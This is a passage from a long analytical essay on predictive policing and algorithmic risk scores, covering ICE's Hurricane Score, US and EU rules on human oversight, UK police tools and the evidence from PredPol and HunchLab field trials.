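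The point about free will is the strongest of these. The point about neighbourhoods is no defence of person-based lists or bail scores, which are about named people. Loi and colleagues predict how people would react to the two reoffending tools but did not test this, and some people might be more disturbed if a court detained a man because of his hormones.

Their objection to sensitivity is that police often send officers to stations and large events because crime is likely there. The officers would have gone even if no crime had occurred, and few people think this is unfair.

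Loi and colleagues instead propose a counterfactual test of whether a piece of evidence would still be informative in a similar society without the relevant structural injustices, such as segregation and its lasting effects. The first step is to identify the mechanism that links the evidence to crime and check whether it is part of an injustice. If it is, the next step is to imagine the injustice gone and consider whether the link would remain. The table gives some of their results.

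| Evidence | What makes it informative | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term crime records from a segregated neighbourhood | Segregation and disinvestment concentrated poverty and crime there | Fails |
| Past thefts at a busy station | Crowds distract people and give thieves anonymity | Passes |
| Several break-ins on one block within a few nights | Burglars' behaviour follows a short-term pattern | Passes |
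| Video of a crime | The camera recorded the event | Passes |
| A defendant's address or employment status | Both reflect structural disadvantage | Fails |
| A defendant's statement that he intends to flee | He has revealed his own plans | Passes |

Officials may still use evidence that fails the test, but according to Loi and colleagues, they should be more cautious about using it to punish people or restrict their freedom. If a city used the same crime records to decide where to install street lights or fund mediation, the underlying injustice would be another reason to act on them.

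Loi and colleagues admit that the test depends on guesses about a society nobody has observed, but they think reasonable confidence is enough. The test can also give different results for different parts of one program. They say PredPol fails because it relies on long-standing concentrations of crime. But PredPol's model, adapted from one for earthquake aftershocks, also predicts that one burglary will soon lead to others nearby, which resembles the short-term pattern that passes the test.

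The test also does not solve the prison yard puzzle. The 99 per cent figure would pass the test because it does not depend on segregation or any other structural injustice. The test may identify a real unfairness in predictive policing, but a person who objects to being judged by what others did needs a different argument.

### When the state needs only suspicion

Most of these examples concern verdicts, whereas a computed flag usually leads to a stop, a search or an arrest. Gardiner reports that commentators usually put reasonable suspicion at around 10 to 50 per cent and probable cause at around 30 to 60 per cent.

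Such low thresholds weaken the case for requiring a guarantee or knowledge of guilt. An officer who stops someone does not claim to know that the person is guilty, and a brief conversation may produce the missing individual evidence. A convicted prisoner has no comparable chance to clear things up.

Even so, probability alone does not seem to be enough to justify a search or an arrest. Gardiner imagines police who search every underage person arriving at an undergraduate house party because reliable studies show that underage drinking is ubiquitous at most such parties. In her version of the concert example, police arrest people from the audience because each is 87.5 per cent likely to have got in without paying. Both probabilities meet the usual thresholds, but she thinks the police would probably be violating their own code of conduct. People may disagree about such cases, but it seems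 more acceptable to ask everyone at the concert how they got in than to arrest them.

Low thresholds also make group statistics more powerful. As Gardiner notes, realistic statistics about social groups rarely make anyone very likely to be guilty, so they would seldom support a conviction even if courts allowed them. They can more easily make someone 10 or 25 per cent likely to be guilty. In the New York study of weapon stops, about one in four of the stops that the model rated most promising would have found a weapon, a rate well within the usual range for reasonable suspicion.

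Someone who thinks suspicion must be individual would ask what produced each of those estimates. A suspicious bulge is a fact about the pedestrian, and he can explain it. But the model also used the rate at which earlier stops nearby had found weapons, and a resident who never carries one cannot lower that rate by his own conduct.

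## The view that the tool advises and the official decides

Most police forces and immigration agencies, and the companies that supply them, would reply that an officer still has to decide whether to stop that resident. The officer can watch him, ask him a question and let him walk on. The score is only one piece of information, they would say, so buying the software doesn't change who makes the judgement or who is responsible for it.

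In this arrangement, which engineers call a human in the loop, a person must approve or act on the tool's output before it takes effect. Regulators favour it, and much of the law on automated suspicion now depends on it. It gives an agency a tested prediction, while the suspect still faces someone who can listen to him. It also resembles what officials have always done. A judge reads a probation officer's report before sentencing, but the sentence is still regarded as the judge's decision.

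### The Hurricane Score

ICE allows some people to live in the United States while immigration courts decide their cases, on condition that they stay in touch. *Biden administration surveillance and AI tools for tracking and ranking immigrants* (Parvini, Burke and Bedayn, 2024), written for the Associated Press, describes this monitoring programme, which then had nearly 200,000 participants. ICE follows them with GPS trackers or with SmartLINK, a phone app that matches faces and reports locations. The Hurricane Score estimates how likely a participant is to abscond, which here means stop checking in.

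Officers review each case periodically to decide whether to tighten or relax the monitoring. According to DHS, an officer or analyst enters what ICE already knows about the person, and a machine-learning model returns a number from 1 to 5, with 5 the highest risk. ICE built the model, trained it on inactive cases from the programme, and has used it since February 2019. Eric Hysen, then DHS's chief AI officer, wrote to the immigrant rights group Just Futures Law that the inputs include how many violations the person has, how long he has been in the programme, and whether he has a travel document. The department's inventory also lists age and sex, but does not give the weights or the share of people scored 5 who later abscond.

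Hysen wrote that the score "does not make decisions on detention, deportation, or surveillance" and only informs the people who do. A spokesperson told Parvini and colleagues that DHS never uses an AI output as the "sole basis" for a law-enforcement action. But campaigners wrote in Mijente's *Automating Deportation* (2024) that the Hurricane Score and ICE's Risk Classification Assessment "make decisions" about release and electronic monitoring. Paromita Shah, who runs Just Futures Law, fears that people scored as flight risks will stay in detention, where it is harder to prepare a defence.

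In DHS's narrower published description, officers use the score only for people already in the programme. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings From an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security* calls it a "detention scoring program" and places it within the Risk Classification Assessment, which ICE uses to recommend detention or release. Either way, monitoring can lead to arrest. In 2018 employees of the contractor that runs SmartLINK passed immigrants' GPS locations to federal authorities, who arrested more than 40 people.

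Mijente's wording is too strong if officers really do weigh the score against the rest of the file, but this is difficult because the score partly repeats what is in the file. An officer who finds three violations and then a score of 5 may take these as two reasons for stricter monitoring, even though the model has already counted the violations. The score adds something only if the model weighs the facts better than the officer would, and the officer cannot judge that from a single digit.

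### The American rules

DHS listed the Hurricane Score as deployed and "rights-impacting" in its 2024 inventory, according to ICTworks' *Critical Analysis of 2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026). The department shut down some other tools that year, including one that looked for fraud in asylum applications, but kept this one. The 2025 inventory, which DHS published in January 2026, still lists the score as deployed, with the newer label "high-impact".

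That label comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets many of the rules for federal agencies. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), also known as M-25-21, counts a tool's risks even if the tool "merely informs" a decision, so having a human in the loop does not exempt it. Under the previous rules, the legal website Just Security reports, DHS classed some tools as having no impact on rights because a person reviewed their output.

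OMB presumes that risk assessments of individuals in policing and immigration are high-impact, but an agency can still avoid that label by determining in writing that a tool's output is not a "principal basis" for its decisions. DHS did not do this for the Hurricane Score. Yet in the same inventory entry, DHS warns that false positives could affect people if officers relied on the score as a "primary factor", and says that, as a precaution, the score is used as one of many factors. This is hard to reconcile with the high-impact label, though DHS may have kept the default label out of caution.

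OMB sets seven minimum practices for high-impact tools. The table compares them with DHS's answers about the Hurricane Score.

| What OMB requires | What DHS reports |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Done |
| An impact assessment, with independent review inside the agency | Done; the chief AI officer reviewed it |
| Continued monitoring for harm and poor performance | "Sufficient" monitoring in place |
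| Training for the people who use the tool | "Sufficient" training in place |
| Human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable | Fail-safe "not applicable" |
| Human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" | Law, operational limits or government guidance rule out an appeal |
| A way for users and the public to give feedback | Usability testing with users |

These are DHS's assessments of itself, published a few months before OMB's April 2026 deadline. After that date an agency must stop using a high-impact tool that does not comply, though its chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

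The lack of an appeal is the most serious gap. If the officer's judgement protects a participant from a bad score, the participant needs a way to tell another official that the officer judged badly. OMB also states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so anyone challenging the monitoring would need another legal basis.

### The European ban and its exception

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence. The ban applies if the assessment is "based solely on" profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour.

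The European Commission's *Recital 42* gives the official explanation, which is similar to the argument that suspicion must rest on the individual case. Under the recital, the state should judge people on what they have done, and never solely on predictions from factors such as their nationality, number of children, level of debt or type of car. The state needs a suspicion based on objective, verifiable facts, and a human must assess it.

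The Act therefore makes an exception for tools that support a human assessment already based on such facts, if the facts are directly linked to a criminal activity. The police may not use a program that rates a man as a likely burglar because of his address, his debts and his car. But if detectives have found his fingerprints on a window broken in a burglary and use a program to help assess whether he took part, the exception should apply.

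It is less clear whether the ban still applies if the police add a minor fact to the first program and claim that the prediction no longer rests "solely" on profiling. The Commission's guidelines are meant to prevent this. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that an additional element takes a system outside the ban only if it is "real, substantial, and meaningful", which regulators must judge case by case. When the Forum reviewed the prohibitions about a year after they took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement, so the meaning of "solely" remained largely untested.

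The ban also does not cover many forms of automated suspicion. Police may still forecast crime by place if they do not profile individuals, and agencies may predict administrative offences. A European version of the Hurricane Score would probably be lawful unless national law made absconding an offence, because the score predicts missed check-ins rather than crimes. Systems outside the ban can still count as "high-risk", which brings other duties, including human oversight.

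### Oversight by design

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output and stop them. Overseers must be able to override a system's recommendation or ignore the system altogether. The European Commission's *Article 14* also requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead them to question it.

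The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a mistaken match is most likely to end in an arrest.

These oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the kinds of system that police and immigration agencies use, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly, although public authorities must make all their high-risk systems comply by 2 August 2030. A police force could therefore keep using an existing risk tool for almost four more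 years before Article 14 applied to it.

### Checking a hit by hand

EU countries collect air passengers' booking records and search them automatically for possible terrorists and serious criminals. The EU directive behind this scheme requires someone to review every positive match individually "by non-automated means", as European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* notes.

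In June 2022 the EU's highest court ruled on a challenge to the scheme by the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group. It let the directive stand but limited the authorities' powers to what is "strictly necessary", according to its press release (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19*, 2022). The court also required governments to give human reviewers clear, precise and objective criteria for verifying a match, according to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, an analysis of the judgment. Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that they can decide whether to go to court. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this seems to require the authorities to notify people about verified matches, which most national laws did not expressly require.

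In *Court ruling on passenger data*, Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament and an opponent of the scheme, pointed out another limit, which is that the authorities may not use black-box machine learning to give passengers a risk value. This limit supports human review, because a reviewer cannot check a hit properly if nobody can explain what produced it.

The ruling requires human review to involve far more than clicking "approve". This should help a traveller whose name happens to match a suspect's, but it would have done less for Lopez Belloza, because his match was correct.

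### What the official needs

The official's decision is more than a formality only if he has enough information, time, competence and authority to disagree with the tool, and can do so without being penalised.

An officer using the Hurricane Score can see the facts that went into it, but to judge the individual case he also needs facts that did not, such as that a participant missed two check-ins because she was in hospital. Even then, he would not be able to see some of the score's faults. The Dutch probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to predict reoffending. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that an investigation found the algorithm relied on outdated data and misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. The justice ministry told the service to adjust it or stop using it. A probation officer who reads one file at a time is unlikely to notice that a formula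 is out of date.

Time is a particular difficulty because agencies often adopt these tools to save it. DHS says one benefit of the Hurricane Score is that officers can "quickly evaluate" large amounts of information about thousands of participants. An officer who had to review 40 cases in an eight-hour day would have 12 minutes for each. He could read the score in a second, but 12 minutes might not be enough to find out about the hospital.

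Training can make an officer more competent, and both OMB and the AI Act provide for it. But a general warning about automation bias does not help him identify which scores are wrong. He also has to disagree in the right cases, which bail research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang suggests is difficult. Most judges in their study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea", although people do not always judge AI decisions well.

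An officer with the formal authority to override a score may still have good reason not to. If he relaxes the monitoring of someone scored 5 who then disappears, his superiors can see from the file that he ignored a warning. If he keeps an ankle monitor on someone who would have attended every appointment anyway, nobody will discover the mistake. An officer who wants to protect his career will follow high scores, even if his agency has never told him to. Article 14 gives overseers the power to depart from a system's output but does not protect them from blame for doing so. Neither Article 14 nor OMB's seven practices sets a minimum time for considering a case.

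Ben Green, an American scholar who has criticised laws that rely on human oversight, wants agencies to take more responsibility for the systems they use. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises his proposal for "institutional oversight", under which an agency would have to justify and evaluate a system and submit it to democratic review and approval. This would be a better way to find a fault like OxRec's than relying on individual officers. Someone would still have to check the facts of each case, for example by asking the woman with two missed check-ins where she had been.

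## The view that these tools should be abandoned

Campaigners who want police and immigration agencies to give up these tools think the tools help an institution do whatever it already wants to do, at lower cost and with an appearance of neutrality. If the aim is wrong, they argue, a more accurate model only helps the institution pursue it more efficiently, and the official who reviews the output still works for the same institution. An officer who asks a person for an explanation can help her only if his agency lets him act on her answer, and the campaigners doubt that it will.

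Mijente and Just Futures Law argue that DHS should abandon these tools. They write that, however accurate a program is, it furthers "a fundamentally violent mission" when immigration and policing agencies use it. Their best evidence doesn't depend on that premise, which anyone who thinks deportation is legitimate will reject. In 2012 ICE introduced the Risk Classification Assessment, a detention tool that considers such things as a person's criminal record, family and time at their current address. ICE changed it in 2015 and 2017 so that it would not recommend release for anyone. After that, a better estimate of who would abscond could not have led the tool to recommend release.

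The campaigners also think human review is not enough, because a reviewer often cannot tell that an output is wrong, and one who is biased or under pressure can use it to justify an unfair decision. One of their examples is a program that compared asylum seekers' written accounts and looked for repeated wording as a sign of fraud. Similar software in education has wrongly flagged people who are not native English speakers. An overworked asylum officer who is biased against an applicant could cite such a flag as an objective reason to refuse.

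Mijente demanded that DHS suspend or end its use of AI in immigration decisions and enforcement by December 2024 unless it complied with federal rules, which included telling people when AI had contributed to a decision against them. The argument behind this demand goes further, because if the agency's mission makes the tools harmful, they would still be harmful after DHS had followed every rule.

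### A case against a whole class of tools

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Against Predictive Optimization*, arguing that the tools fail to provide what their developers promise, usually accuracy, fairness and efficiency. They deliberately avoid criticising any institution's mission, because an official who buys software can dismiss such criticism as beyond his control.

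"Against Predictive Optimization" uses the term "predictive optimization" for using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. Bail scores built with machine learning fit this definition, and the Hurricane Score seems to fit it too. PredPol does not fit because it makes forecasts about places. The airport programme does not fit either, because it makes no predictions. The paper's argument is also weaker when an official treats the score as one factor among several.

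The paper illustrates the problem with an imaginary state that abolishes its minimum driving age and gives licences only to applicants whom a model rates as unlikely to crash. Wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so poorer teenagers are less likely to get licences. Some families move to richer areas to improve their children's scores. Teenagers who pass assume they are safe drivers and take more risks. The paper makes seven general objections, which the table pairs with examples.

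| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Higher bail, set because of a risk score, can itself make reoffending more likely |
| The tool predicts a stand-in for what matters | Developers predict arrests because they cannot observe all crime |
| The training data do not match the place of use | In some areas that use one bail tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, which leads courts to detain too many people |
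| Social outcomes are hard to predict | People commit some crimes on the spur of the moment |
| Errors fall unevenly on different groups | If two groups have different base rates, a calibrated tool cannot give them equal false positive rates |
| A proper appeal takes time and money | Dutch authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, and many could not get false data corrected |
| People adapt to the measure | Defendants can guess which answers to a risk questionnaire will lower their scores |

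The first objection, and the least familiar, is that predicting what someone will do does not establish how best to respond. Kleinberg and several co-authors have defended prediction with the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. He only needs to know whether it will rain, because carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather. Wang and colleagues say they have not found a single real policy problem like this. A court that expects a defendant to miss his hearing could jail him or help him get there, and his risk score does not show which would work better. The New York bail study compared only jail and release, so it cannot show how many defendants would have come to court with help.

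People who want these tools abandoned believe the objections apply to all of them, because each objection arises from a step that every developer has to take, such as choosing an outcome to predict or collecting past cases. Most of the remedies also remove one of the tool's selling points. Developers could run experiments to find out what detention does to people, but they might wait years for the results. An agency could offer a real appeal, but it would then need staff to explain the model and review the decisions, which would use up much of the money it had hoped to save.

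"Against Predictive Optimization" tests this on eight important tools, including the COMPAS score used in American courts, chosen from 47 possible examples found in a search of 387 reports, articles and web pages. It finds at least some evidence of all seven flaws in all eight tools. Much of the evidence is partial, and some comes from similar tools, because developers disclose so little. The evidence shows that the flaws are common, but not that they make a tool worse than the official it advises. Judges also find it hard to predict what people will do, and they don't know what effect jail will have on a particular defendant.

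Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed tool may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harm. They therefore call these tools "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that the developer and the agency must justify a tool before it is used, and they provide 27 questions to answer first. They do not call for complete abolition, since a tool that passed could stay in use.

### Crime prediction in the United Kingdom

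Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism*, published in February 2025, calls for an outright ban on these tools. Amnesty found that at least 33 police forces, almost three-quarters of those in the UK, had used tools to predict crime. Of these, 32 had used tools that assess places and 11 had used tools that assess people, so ten had used both.

According to Amnesty International UK, London's Metropolitan Police can use intelligence reports to profile people who have never committed a crime. Essex Police used data on people's associates, mental health and drug use in a model of knife crime and violence. In Manchester, police tried to keep people away from a cultural event because a database linked them to gangs. A youth organisation in London said officers had told some of its members they were being stopped because they were "on a database", without saying which one.

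The group's statistics are weaker evidence against the tools themselves. In the year to March 2023, police carried out 24.5 searches for every 1,000 Black people and 5.9 for every 1,000 white people, a ratio of about four to one. The ratio was also a little over four to one in the London borough of Lambeth, where a form of risk terrain modelling influenced patrols from September 2020. In neighbouring Southwark it was 3.3 to one. Showing that the software had made policing more discriminatory would require comparing the same areas before and after its introduction, or comparing them with similar areas that did not use it.

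Abolitionists do not have to claim that the software made things worse. If a tool reproduces what the police already do, the ratios should be similar with and without it. But then banning the tool alone might not reduce them either.

Liberty, a British civil liberties group, draws a different conclusion from similar evidence. Cardoso (2026), in *Police use of AI*, describes a database that Bristol City Council and the local police used to build models that gave adults and children risk scores. The database held data on more than 90 per cent of the city's population, including mental health records and free school meals. Officials quietly shut down two models after years of use because the scores were inaccurate. A police ethics committee had warned in 2016 that the public must be told, but nobody told them. The force said it had a group to review the ethics of its AI, but records from 2023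 showed that the group had never met, because the force had not identified any model that raised an ethical issue.

Even so, Cardoso does not ask for a ban. She wants a law that covers new police technology as it appears, rules on what forces may buy, and a regulator with the power to hold them to account. She also thinks a human must make the final decision and be liable for it.

The Ministry of Justice has explored whether it could predict who will kill. In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch published documents about a "homicide prediction project" that used probation and police records. Officials had since given the project a less explicit name. The ministry said the project was only research and used data only on people with at least one conviction. Statewatch thought the documents showed that it also used data on people with no convictions. The research itself does not mark anyone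 as a suspect, but homicide is so rare that a version put into use would probably flag many people who would never kill anyone.

### PoliceAI and the government's answer

The government has not accepted the case for a ban. It is spending £4 million on an interactive map, due by 2030, that will predict theft, knife crime and other offences in England and Wales. Andy Marsh, who heads the College of Policing, the professional body for the police, wants to use predictive tools to identify the 1,000 men who pose the greatest danger to women and girls, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI*.

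In June 2026 the government launched PoliceAI, a national centre hosted by the College. Accounts of its budget differ because ministers announced several overlapping sums. The launch announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, puts the centre's budget at £75 million over three years. An early notice was titled *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker*, but the government's factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), explains that the £115 million also pays for other projects. Another £26 million for a national facial recognition system brings the package to £141 million.

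PoliceAI will test AI tools, help forces adopt them and publish a register of those in use. In its first year it plans to have up to ten forces trial software that sorts and summarises digital evidence. It will also work on detecting deepfakes and tracing stolen goods. Most of this has little to do with predicting crime, so the centre is a poor example of what Amnesty wants to ban.

In *Policing minister on the launch of PoliceAI*, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, accepted some of the critics' concerns, saying that AI "will never have a zero-error rate". She cited a case in which an AI model invented a football match involving Maccabi Tel Aviv, and West Midlands Police relied on it when deciding whether to ban the club's fans from a game. Her answer was better training, independent tests for accuracy and bias, and a register that every force would have to complete, with a first version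 due by autumn 2026.

The register would meet one of Amnesty's demands, but the group also wants people to have a clear way to challenge predictions about them. PoliceAI also lacks the powers that Cardoso wants. The *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* factsheet states that PoliceAI will not make ethical judgements on whether a force should use a tool, and leaves that decision to chief officers. If PoliceAI's tests showed that a tool was biased, a chief officer would still have to obey equality law, but PoliceAI apparently could not stop the officer from using it. Its other job is to help the police adopt AI quickly, which may make it reluctant to discourage them.

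### City bans and the reformers' reply

Santa Cruz in California, an early user of PredPol, became the first US city to ban predictive policing in June 2020. The council can still approve a tool if it finds that the technology is supported by sound research, protects civil rights and will not perpetuate bias. The ban is therefore closer to the burden of proof that Wang and colleagues propose than to permanent abolition.

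Santa Cruz does not appear to have repealed its ban, but such bans can be weakened. New Orleans banned predictive policing and facial recognition in December 2020, and in 2022 its council let police use facial recognition again in violent crime investigations. A ban may also not cover forecasting software that a vendor sells as part of a larger package. Chicago and Los Angeles dropped their lists of named people without banning such lists by law.

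Reformers reply that an agency that drops a tool still has the same officers, with the same discretion and perhaps fewer records of how they use it. New York police made their weapon stops without a risk score, and researchers could show how weak the grounds were only because officers had to fill in a form after each stop. Software can leave a similar record. When civil rights groups sued ICE in 2020 over its "rigged" detention tool, they could point to a specific change in the software. If managers had simply told officers to stop releasing people, that might have been much harder to prove. Wang and colleagues similarly concede that removing hiring software does nothing about the root causes unless the institution changes too.

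Public rules could require agencies to keep such records and open them to outsiders. Abolitionists can answer that agencies have often failed to follow existing rules. All police chiefs in England and Wales signed a covenant in 2023 committing them to use AI transparently, and Cardoso says the public is still waiting for them to honour it.

The reformers' reply is also stronger for some tools than for others. If a court drops its bail score, a judge must still decide whether to release each defendant. But no officer at Logan Airport would have picked Lopez Belloza out of the crowd on his own judgement. If TSA stopped sending its passenger lists, ICE would lose most of the arrests that depend on them. Supporters of the programme would see that as a reason to keep it, but it also means that abolition would do much more than hand the same decision back to an official.

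## Whether place forecasts predict crime or police attention

PredPol, the software that Santa Cruz banned, marked places and left officers to decide what to do there. Its developers claimed that it could identify where burglaries and car thefts were likely to happen next. Critics replied that it was trained on police records, so it would keep sending officers back to places they had already been patrolling. Both could be partly right, because police records include real burglaries but also reflect where officers chose to patrol.

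### How PredPol scored a map cell

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, set out the model. The software divided a police area into cells of 150 by 150 metres, about the size of a city block, and calculated an expected crime rate for each one:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first part is a constant background rate. The second adds a boost for every earlier crime in the cell, and the boost fades with time, as aftershocks do. The values in the table are invented for illustration.

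| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| λ(t) | Expected crimes per day in the cell at time t | To be calculated |
| μ | Background rate | 0.02 a day, or about seven crimes a year |
| tᵢ | Time of each earlier crime in the cell | Two days ago and ten days ago |
| θ | Average number of further crimes that one crime directly sets off | 0.3 |
| ω | How quickly the boost fades | 0.1 a day |

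The crime two days ago adds 0.3 × 0.1 × exp(−0.2), which is 0.0246. The crime ten days ago adds 0.3 × 0.1 × exp(−1), which is 0.0110. Adding the background rate gives 0.0556 crimes a day, nearly three times the usual level. That is still only one crime every 18 days, so the chance of a crime in the cell during a 12-hour shift is just under 3 per cent.

The program estimated the real values from the previous 365 days of records. It started with a guess, calculated how likely each past crime was to be an aftershock of an earlier one, and used those probabilities to improve the guess. It repeated the calculation until the values barely changed. It then ranked the cells and put the top 20 on a map for each shift. It used no information about residents' race or income.

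The maps changed slowly, despite the comparison with aftershocks. In the Southwest Division of the Los Angeles police, 97 per cent of the cells on one day's map appeared again the next day, and 62 per cent were still there a month later. For a human crime analyst's maps, the figures were 27 and 3 per cent. PredPol was therefore mostly finding long-term hot spots, which supports Loi and colleagues' reason for saying that it fails their test.

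### Three field trials

Mohler and colleagues first compared the program with human analysts on shifts when nobody was patrolling the test cells. In Southwest, the program's cells contained 4.7 per cent of the burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, and the analyst's contained 2.1 per cent. Cells picked at random would have contained about 1 per cent. In Maidstone, in the English county of Kent, the program's cells contained 9.8 per cent of crimes and those chosen by an analyst who tracked known offenders contained 6.8 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for random cells. This is good evidence that the program can predict recorded crime better than some analysts, although at least nine crimes in ten happened outside the marked cells.

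To test whether the forecasts helped prevent crime, the researchers ran a trial in three Los Angeles divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. On each of 510 days, a random draw decided whether officers received the program's map or the analyst's. The maps looked the same, and officers did not know there were two kinds. They were told to "get in the box", meaning to patrol the marked cells, when they had time. On days with the program's map, more patrol time in the cells was associated with less crime across the division, with an estimated reduction of 7.4 per cent for an average amount of patrol. On days with the analyst's map, the reduction was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

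That does not show that the program prevented more crime than the analyst. The difference between the two effects is smaller than its own standard error, so chance could easily account for it. The draw also decided which map officers received but not how long they stayed in the cells. On days with many crimes, officers would have had more calls to answer and less time to patrol the cells, which could produce the same pattern even if patrols prevented nothing. In Foothill Division, police recorded a total of 346 crimes on the 62 days with the program's map and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's.

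Five of the seven researchers also had a commercial interest in the result. The paper discloses that two had founded PredPol and three sat on its board of advisers. The other two worked for the police forces that took part.

In 2012, police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested their own model in a trial evaluated by RAND, a US research institute. Three districts received maps of the blocks where the model predicted property crime, and three comparison districts received maps of recent crimes. Both groups had overtime money for special operations. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, part of a catalogue of policing studies, summarises the outcome as "No evidence of an effect", though with only six districts the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. RAND also noted that staff spent a lot of time making the maps by hand, and that it was hard to coordinate a consistent response to them. The trial was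 funded by NIJ, the Justice Department's research arm. NIJ's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* repeats the evaluators' advice that both groups in future trials should use the same tactics and the same amount of effort.

*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) compared ways for police to use crime forecasts. For every eight-hour shift, a program called HunchLab chose three map cells in each police district, using past crimes and features such as bus stops, schools and vacant houses. The trial randomly divided 20 districts into four groups. In the first, officers heard about the predicted cells at roll-call. In the second, officers in a marked car did little except patrol those cells, and in the third, officers did the same in an unmarked car. The fourth group carried on as usual without the software. The trial covered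 property crime in the summer of 2015 and violent crime the following winter.

Only the marked cars appeared to help. Property crime in and around the predicted cells was 31 per cent lower than expected during the shift, and 40 per cent lower in the eight hours after it. These percentages reflect few crimes. The predicted areas in the comparison districts had 68 property crimes in three months, or about 14 per district, so a 31 per cent fall would mean roughly four fewer in each. Ratcliffe and colleagues doubted that this was enough to affect a whole district. CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department registry, calls the fall statistically significant but rates the experiment as a whole "No Effects".

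The cars may also have done more than the forecasts to reduce crime. The comparison districts had neither the software nor a dedicated car, so the trial cannot show whether a car sent to last year's hot spots would have done as well. HunchLab's predictions were better than chance, since the predicted areas made up 6.8 per cent of the comparison districts and contained 13.9 per cent of their property crime. The trials in Los Angeles and Shreveport did compare one kind of map with another, but neither established that the computed map prevented more crime.

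### Checking the forecasts in Plainfield

PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021. The Markup, an American news organisation that investigates technology, later obtained enough records from one customer, the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, to check the software's forecasts. The Plainfield police told reporters that they rarely, if ever, used the software to direct patrols. This made the city a useful test, because patrols guided by the forecasts could hardly have deterred the predicted crimes.

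The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) covers 23,760 predictions from February to December 2018. The reporters excluded 129 that coincided with a patrol, then checked whether a crime of the predicted type occurred in the predicted place and shift. They enlarged each prediction box slightly to include near matches.

| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
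|---|---|---|
| Predictions without a patrol | 5,722 | 10,104 |
| Share that matched a reported crime | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Reported crimes | 139 | 116 |
| Reported crimes that a prediction matched | 20 | 8 |

Fewer than 100 predictions across all types came true, a success rate below half a per cent, according to the investigation published in Wired as *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023).

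Here too, the base-rate problem makes that figure sound worse than it is. Plainfield had only 336 crimes of the predicted types in the whole period. If each crime could match just one prediction, a perfect forecaster who had to make 23,760 predictions would have been right 1.4 per cent of the time. Victims also fail to report many crimes, and The Markup cites a federal survey in which only 41 per cent of victims of violence had told the police. If unreported robberies and assaults followed the same pattern as reported ones, counting them would raise the success rate from 0.6 to about 1.4 per cent.

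A better measure is the share of crimes that the software predicted, which in Plainfield was 34 out of 336, or 10 per cent. The Markup considered this only slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but did not calculate how many crimes random predictions would have matched. A similar share in Maidstone was far better than chance, because the marked cells covered about a thousandth of the area. A single burglary prediction was still of little use to a Plainfield officer, because a burglary occurred in the marked box during the shift only about one time in a thousand.

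### How a forecast can feed on itself

The Plainfield check used reported crime as its measure of actual crime. If those records depend on where police patrol, a forecast can match them well and still be wrong about where crime happens.

A feedback loop could begin if people in two neighbourhoods use drugs equally often but police patrol one more heavily. Officers there see and record more drug offences, so the model gives that neighbourhood a higher score and commanders send more patrols. Those patrols find still more offences, which go into the next day's forecast. Police record fewer of the offences in the other neighbourhood, so the records don't show that drug use is the same in both, and the error goes uncorrected.

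In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared police records of drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimated drug use. They estimated how many drug users lived in each part of the city by combining a national survey of drug use with a computer-generated population that resembled Oakland's. Drug use was spread fairly evenly, but police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have sent police to Black residents' neighbourhoods so often that Black people would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white people, although both groups used drugs at similar rates.

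The first result shows that the model reproduces a bias already in the records. To study the feedback loop, Lum and Isaac repeated the year's simulation, adding 20 per cent to the crimes that police observed wherever the algorithm sent them. The gap between the predicted crime rate in the targeted areas and the lower rate elsewhere kept growing. The 20 per cent was an assumption, since nobody had measured how much extra crime such patrols would find.

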